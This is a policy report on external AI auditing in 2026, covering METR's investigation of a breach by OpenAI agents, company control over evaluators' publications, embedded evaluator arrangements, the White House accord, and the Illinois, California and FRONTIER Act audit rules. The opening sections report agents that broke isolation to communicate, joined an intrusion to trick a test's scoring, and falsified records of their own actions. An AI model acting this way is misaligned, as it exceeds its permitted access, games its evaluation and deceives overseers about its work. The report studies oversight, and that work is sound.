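The investigators also checked whether the evidence was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in this selection, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

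METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and began looking for ways to cheat. Some also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. At least 7% of the transcripts contained such changes, but all the changes the investigators found were small experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

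The inquiry also changed the explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test. METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. If METR is right, guarding the answers more closely won't be enough to prevent similar behaviour.

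The investigators had too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. The investigators saw no sign that it lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than a reader might assume from the number of transcripts.

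The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. The investigators at OpenAI had access to both documents and people, but only for six days.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's admission that it had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. METR's team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. Readers therefore have an independent account of the agents' behaviour but depend largely on OpenAI for information about its own mistakes.

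The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises OpenAI for dictating the terms. It also says the full story may still be unknown and calls METR's report the most comprehensive account so far. Both of these points are fair, since METR covered only about a week of a two-month episode, but in far more depth than OpenAI did.

### Who controlled what METR published

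In all four of these reviews, METR had signed an agreement that let the company see the text before publication.

| Review | The company's power over the text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first sabotage report, October 2025 | Review for confidential information | Nothing |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, October 2025 | Review and approval | METR removed a comparison between OpenAI's draft paper and the published one |
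| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Redaction and a general right to veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue |
| The Hugging Face breach, August 2026 | Removal of any non-public information, except the general scope and terms | OpenAI removed some technical details and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |

OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but its contracts require its written approval before an assessor publishes anything. METR removed a comparison from the gpt-oss review. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear risk thresholds, the one urgent point still unresolved. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

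Anthropic could veto publication because the review process was still a pilot, but it did not do so. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had been published. This is a useful safeguard, but METR wants future companies to be able only to redact reviews, not veto them.

A company can also influence a report without removing anything. METR admits that during the OpenAI inquiry its staff worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected judgment calls in drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions. It had refused payment but still depended on companies for access, a problem that a pooled fund for auditors would not solve.

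### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to CNBC (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

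OpenAI disputed this account, saying it was committed to working with outside assessors and was finalising contracts with several. The public evidence does not show who is right. A company must be able to punish leaks of genuinely sensitive information, but employees who share it may believe they acted properly.

If employees do not know what they may tell an evaluator, their safest choice is to say very little. Developers could reduce this problem by giving staff a written list of what they may discuss and a named person to ask about anything else. Without such rules, an evaluator who hears no complaints can't tell whether staff have none or are afraid to voice them.

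### Small evaluators and very large developers

CNBC counts METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among a handful of small groups that developers now want support from. It reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. CNBC also reports that Vals AI, a company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

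Evaluators' funding is growing quickly, but their work is expensive. The free credits METR used in six days at OpenAI were worth about 3% of everything it received in 2024. An evaluator that had to pay for its own computing would struggle to do several such inquiries a year.

Chiodo also told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. METR could not match every role at even one leading developer without neglecting the other developers. Kevin Werbach, director of a research centre on accountable AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

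An evaluator's size also affects its independence, since a small evaluator with few developers to study has a strong reason not to offend any of them. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks whether an auditor will lose business for publishing an unfavourable report.

### What inside access added

Anyone with ordinary accounts can give the same tasks to several companies' models and compare the results without the developers' help. A customer choosing between models would learn more from such a comparison than from METR's reviews, each of which examined one company's work on different terms.

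Tests of public models would have missed the main model in the Hugging Face breach, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Only OpenAI could provide the transcripts, which supported a different explanation of the attack from the one OpenAI first gave. Inside access to Anthropic likewise exposed a mistaken answer about training, which Anthropic's staff caught only when METR asked for details.

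With gpt-oss, the main benefit was that METR could recommend better tests while OpenAI could still keep the weights private. Inside access added least to the reciprocal tests, where relaxed filters were almost the only advantage over an ordinary account.

METR found these errors in material the companies had agreed to share. It could not insist on seeing OpenAI's risk thresholds or investigate why OpenAI's staff missed the warning signs before the breach. A reviewer with a right to that information could have told the public much more about how OpenAI manages risk.

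## The voluntary audit pledges of September to December 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, outside reviewers worked with frontier developers one assignment at a time. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that his company would let them stay on after an assignment ended. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that companies had to slow down or risk losing control of it. He called for every frontier company to host a team of outside evaluators, for the companies to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and for governments to coordinate worldwide.

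Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), Amodei promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". They would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess during training whether models were aligned (roughly, whether they do what their developer intends). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "independent evaluators with employee-like access" the same day, as Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*.

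Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators inside a company can study a model long before its release, which is when the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach arose. They can also find out whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

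1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
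4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

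Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The accord does not mention employee-level access, so Anthropic and OpenAI signed up to less than their chief executives had already promised.

### The deadlines of 3 December

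The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
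- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

The sequence is awkward for auditors because a company may hire one a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to use. The board committee may then review compliance before the auditor has any findings, since even a basic AAL-1 audit takes at least a few weeks. Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

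The purpose of the audit has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. But Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House saying that companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is one of the controls, so an auditor who did it would have to assess their own work.

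### The evaluators at Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes trying to make Anthropic's models misbehave. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. This is more than ten times the funding commitments that METR announced in August. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

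Accenture does not meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) sets a test that is easier to pass. It rules out evaluators that own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally, and Accenture has many other clients. Faculty's evaluators would still be reporting on an important business partner of their parent company, Accenture.

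METR's terms are much stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can also publish without prior approval, whereas Anthropic held a veto over METR's review in March.

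METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, may publish without permission. In the lowest tier, SecureBio and others carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. That requirement fits poorly with SecureBio's rule that developers may not hide poor results.

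Some critics doubt METR's independence or capacity. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, while METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors at large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Six people can investigate a few important questions well, but a lack of findings on everything else would not be evidence that it was safe.

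### The evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI took two months longer than Anthropic to name its outside assessors. In September it published principles for assessors that included time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In October it dismissed the three employees, two of whom blamed their dismissal on their contacts with evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the firms' work supports its commitments under the accord.

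Apollo Research and Transluce have published many of their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. The table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
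| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records. OpenAI may withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | A handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected alignment tests and many transcripts. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages its employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved. If others make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
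| Publication | No prior approval. Anthropic may ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture | OpenAI may ask for cuts to confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may ask for cuts to non-public information. No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could not tell the public, though it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full report.

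Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets the company delay an awkward finding. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce will report which of its requests for access OpenAI turned down.

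METR's plans at OpenAI are less settled. It intends to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. METR would choose its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

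Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's help may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to count as an audit.

Even Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The pilots are useful, and Mowshowitz welcomes them, but they do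 not fulfil Altman's promise.

### What the accord leaves to the companies

The accord does cover some of what an audit standard must specify. It names several risks, and because it applies to training as well as deployment, a fair reading would include models that never reach customers. Each company can decide most of the rest for itself:

- Criteria: the auditor assesses whether controls work as intended, and the company decides what it intends. If it designs a filter to block 90% of dangerous questions about biology, the filter works as intended when it lets one in ten through. The company also writes the minimum standards due in January.
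- Access: the company could give the auditor its source code and training records, or a few prepared presentations.
- Qualifications and independence: anyone can be the auditor, including a firm that helped to design the controls.
- Publication: neither the public nor the government has to receive the report. The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, not for naming one.
- Completion: an audit could continue indefinitely without a conclusion.
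- Sanctions: no agency supervises the companies, and they face no penalty under the accord for missing a deadline. Trump said they would be "policing each other", but none of the four layers gives one company a right to inspect another.

A company could therefore hire a friendly consultancy on 31 December, limit the audit to one product, keep the report secret and still announce that it had honoured the accord.

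Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that without rules on auditors' qualifications and independence, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work. She also thinks audits need expertise in both AI models and corporate controls, because people who test models may know little about corporate controls and professional auditors may know little about models.

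Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, including AIUC-1 audits, so the rules Desai wants would probably bring it business. They could also exclude small research groups that understand models well but have no accreditation. But her main objection is sound. The National Law Review identifies the same omissions, and the contracts at Anthropic and OpenAI already show how far terms can differ between companies that signed the same text.

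### Whether weak audits are better than none

The pledges' greatest advantage is speed. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after Amodei's essay, far faster than most legislatures could pass an audit law. The parties can also revise their terms quickly. Transluce's pilot should end in January, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a deeper assessment early in 2027.

The accord also makes it easier for companies to be cautious. A company that submits to audits alone may lose time to competitors that don't, but the accord commits six rivals to the same steps. However, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers have not signed it.

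Trying out audits before making them compulsory may lead to better laws. Nobody yet knows how many evaluators a company needs or which records evaluators find most useful, and the first contracts should provide some answers. The National Law Review describes the accord as a possible template for legislation, in which the government sets minimum rules for controls and auditors while companies and evaluators work out the technical details. Such rules might stay useful longer than detailed instructions on how to build an AI model.

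The most obvious objection is that the companies are setting the terms of their own supervision, which critics told CNBC is like asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. A weak audit could also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. The day after the signing, before any auditor had assessed anything under the accord, Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that each company's technology would work as intended. If all six companies announce in January that they have external auditors, many people will assume that those auditors have found the models safe, even though some may have barely started.

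Reassured voters may put less pressure on lawmakers. Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a light approach that came amid growing calls for regulation. Some members of Congress were unimpressed from the start. In ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna responds to Amodei's pledge by demanding civil and criminal liability for AI that breaks the law. Representative Ted Lieu calls outside evaluators a good step but says they will have limited effect if a company can't control its models.

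The early evidence goes against the concern that audits give false reassurance. In November METR published a report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. According to NPR, the report alarmed people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation. But METR has the strongest publication rights of any evaluator whose terms are known. False reassurance is much more likely where an auditor reports only to the company, which can then summarise the findings as it likes.

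The signatories could easily reduce this danger by publishing each auditor's name and contract terms when they hire them. Transluce did so before it started work, so readers of its report will already know that it could not cover OpenAI's internal models.

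## Audit laws in Illinois and California and the federal FRONTIER Act

No official can fine a company for breaking the White House accord. Illinois and California went further in 2026 and passed laws on AI audits. Illinois requires the largest developers to pay for an audit every year and lets them hire any competent auditor. California instead regulates the auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and license the organisations that do the most demanding ones.

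### Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The state Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic backed it, according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and Illinois added the yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

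The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the computing total.

From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks of models that only its own staff use. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

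The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains these rules. Besides the framework, that section requires a transparency report with each new model and a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The auditor must also describe its methods, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

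The independence rules prohibit the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. There is no waiting period, so an auditor could take a job with the company the day after signing the report. The state does not keep a list of approved auditors, but auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models.

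The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may forbid copying or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, and the Act gives them no clear right to demand the full report. This is too weak, because officials need the redacted details more than anyone else does.

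The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

The Act also protects employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to outside auditors. This looks like a serious omission after the dispute over whether OpenAI dismissed staff for talking to evaluators.

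### California regulates auditors but does not require audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. Both apply to AI systems in general, not just frontier models.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a research group that only measures what a model can do would not normally have to register.

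Mondaq summarises the main duties of a registered auditor:

- She may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity.
- She may not evaluate her own earlier work, or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject at the audited company in the past 12 months.
- Her report must give the scope, results, supporting documentation, remedies for any deficiencies and the limits of the audit. It must also describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and include a signed statement of compliance with the law.
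- She must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

CalMatters adds that auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency, which can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because their own board supervises them.

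California's conflict rules are broader than those in Illinois. Accenture, for example, has a large joint business with Anthropic but, as far as is known, owns no shares in it. An Illinois court might have to decide whether that joint business is a "financial interest". California's rules expressly include business relationships, so Accenture would find it harder to argue there that it could audit Anthropic.

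SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. The agency will designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable ways to measure them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets IVOs accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, and disclose relevant changes in their governance or funding. The agency can suspend or end a designation.

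The law explicitly does not require any developer to undergo an audit, but it offers a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may therefore treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But the wording does not favour either side, so an injured person could also point to an audit that warned the company about the fault that caused the harm.

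### The governor's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, California Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its opening paragraphs refer to AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The order brings forward the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027.

It also speeds up the register, but sources disagree on the new date. Mondaq gives 1 May 2027 in one place and 1 December 2027 in another. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) says the agency must complete key work by 1 December, so that is probably the right date for the register. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

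TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals that the order gave a group of experts to consider. Frontier companies might have to host an IVO in their laboratories and have their safety documents verified. They might also need a "kill switch" to shut down a model, and an IVO would test the switch continually. Companies might also have to report more incidents in which they lose control of a model, such as the Hugging Face attack.

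The recommendations were due on 16 November and appeared two days later. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports three main proposals:

- The state should set baseline safety standards, and independent testers should check companies against them during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
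- The state should have power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

This would make California's voluntary scheme compulsory and add real audit criteria, but these are only recommendations so far. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to adopt them.

### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

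Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and it had not advanced by early September.

The bill uses the same computing threshold as Illinois, but sorts developers by both revenue and spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

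A company must meet both conditions, so one that had spent $20 billion on research but sold almost nothing would belong to neither tier. It would still have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but it would not need an audit. The Illinois revenue threshold has the same weakness, so companies such as Safe Superintelligence could stay outside both laws for years. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could close this gap.

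The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they followed it. Much of the wording matches the Illinois Act, including the conflict-of-interest rules and the 30-day deadline for publication. But the auditor would also have access to staff and systems, and the company would have to send the government an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

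Very large developers would also need an IVO, which under this bill means an organisation with a federal licence. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only inside the company.

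The procedure would work as follows:

1. The IVO reports at least every six months, sending its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
2. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any weaknesses.
3. Within seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company publishes a redacted version and sends the government a summary of the findings, including the IVO's opinion.

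If new information makes an earlier favourable finding invalid, the IVO has seven days to say so. This would partly solve the problem of outdated conclusions. Sending the first version of the report directly to the government also prevents a company from hiding faults it fixes before publication.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier, broader draft from June, included a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. The FRONTIER Act has no such section, although its auditors and IVOs would depend heavily on what employees tell them.

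### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last at most 45 days. If the company requested a hearing, the order could end sooner, seven days after the Secretary's decision. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger were too urgent. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding.

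Companies could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force during the case. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could use another route to restrict a model on the same grounds.

Anthropic has proposed a lighter alternative to the FRONTIER Act. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on 16 October, and The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards. That difference matters if a model is already spreading through other companies' networks. Safety advocates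 criticised the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause that would override state laws.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Large developers every year; very large ones also need continuing assessment |
| Who may do it | Anyone competent with no financial interest in the company | Registered auditors; IVO status is optional | Anyone competent for the yearly audit; licensed IVOs for the assessment |
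| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the Act and the company's framework | Controls needed to comply with state law; IVOs must be able to assess risks | Compliance with the framework; for very large developers, also whether safeguards are adequate |
| Maximum fine for a developer without an audit | $1 million at first, then $3 million per violation | None | $1 million a day |

### The same weak framework under each design

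Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and publishes a framework that covers every required subject but commits it to very little, and its staff follow the framework perfectly. Before each public release, they ask the model for a complete recipe for a known pathogen, and they release the model if it does not provide one. They don't test whether it would help with the individual steps. For models used only inside the company, managers discuss the risks at a meeting every three months.

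In Illinois, the auditor would probably conclude that the company had substantially complied, because its framework describes how it approaches each subject, as the Act requires. The Act sets no minimum for the number of tests or the model's performance on them. The auditor's recommendations concern ways to comply better, and this company already complies.

The auditor might use the ban on misleading statements to criticise the framework. If the company advertised that its tests "rule out" help with biological weapons, she could report that this was false. A lawyer would then advise the company to use vaguer wording the next year. The Act does not forbid the auditor from calling the framework inadequate, but it does not require her to assess this, and a company that disliked such comments could hire someone else.

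In California, the company does not have to hire anyone. If it hires a registered auditor to check its compliance with state law, the auditor may reach the same conclusion as the one in Illinois. If the company asked an IVO for a full risk assessment, the IVO could test the individual steps and report that the safeguards were poor. But neither law has a publication rule like Illinois's, so the company could withhold the report, much as New York employers did with poor audits of their hiring software.

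Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly auditor would again confirm that the company had followed its framework, unless the framework fell below the government's new minimum. The IVO, however, would have to report the missing tests as a weakness and recommend, for example, that staff test each step separately and include internal models. The government would see the report immediately, and the public would see a redacted version within a month.

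The company might still refuse to change anything. The bill fines developers for missing reports or denying access, but contains no specific fine for inadequate safeguards. The Under Secretary's rules could make corrective action compulsory in some circumstances. Otherwise, the government could issue an emergency order only once the risk was imminent, and a dangerous model could remain in use for a long time before then.

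### Should an auditor judge whether the framework is adequate?

A compliance audit is easier to do consistently, because the auditor compares a company's behaviour with a written promise. But such audits also give companies a reason to promise less. Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company with 200 precise commitments takes a greater legal risk than one with ten vague ones. Over time, honest companies might rewrite their frameworks in ways that make them less useful.

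According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as compliance with state law. The final definition of a covered audit refers only to compliance.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. Licensed verifiers would judge whether a company's framework, if followed properly, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. They could then change their tests as models change, which would be hard for a legislature to do every few months.

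Deciding what "adequate" means is difficult. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people, which is an expected loss of 100 lives. If its developer expects the model to speed up a new medicine and save 1,000 lives, the risk could pass this test, although many people would find it unacceptable.

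An IVO would also need to know the probabilities, which nobody can measure well, and its estimate of the benefits might come largely from the company. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results because one expected greater medical benefits. A separate government limit on the probability of a disaster would be easier to apply and harder to dispute. California's proposed baseline standards could include one.

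The definition still has some value because, without it, an auditor who discovered the missing biology tests would have no duty to report that they mattered. Even a disputed judgment gives the government and the public information that a clean compliance report would not.

### Competing private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act resembles the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2019. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield was among the experts who advised California in November. In such a market, the government sets a goal, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators, which compete to develop better and cheaper methods. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails.

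Competition among verifiers could produce useful tests faster than a government office could, but developers might prefer whichever verifier asked the fewest questions, as Scholl warned. The FRONTIER Act lets each company choose its own IVO and does not provide for a common fund or random assignment, so its protection against lenient auditors is incomplete by the standard of the Gujarat experiment.

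The bill includes something like Gujarat's re-checks. The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the company had failed to fix it. This would give IVOs a reason to report every serious concern.

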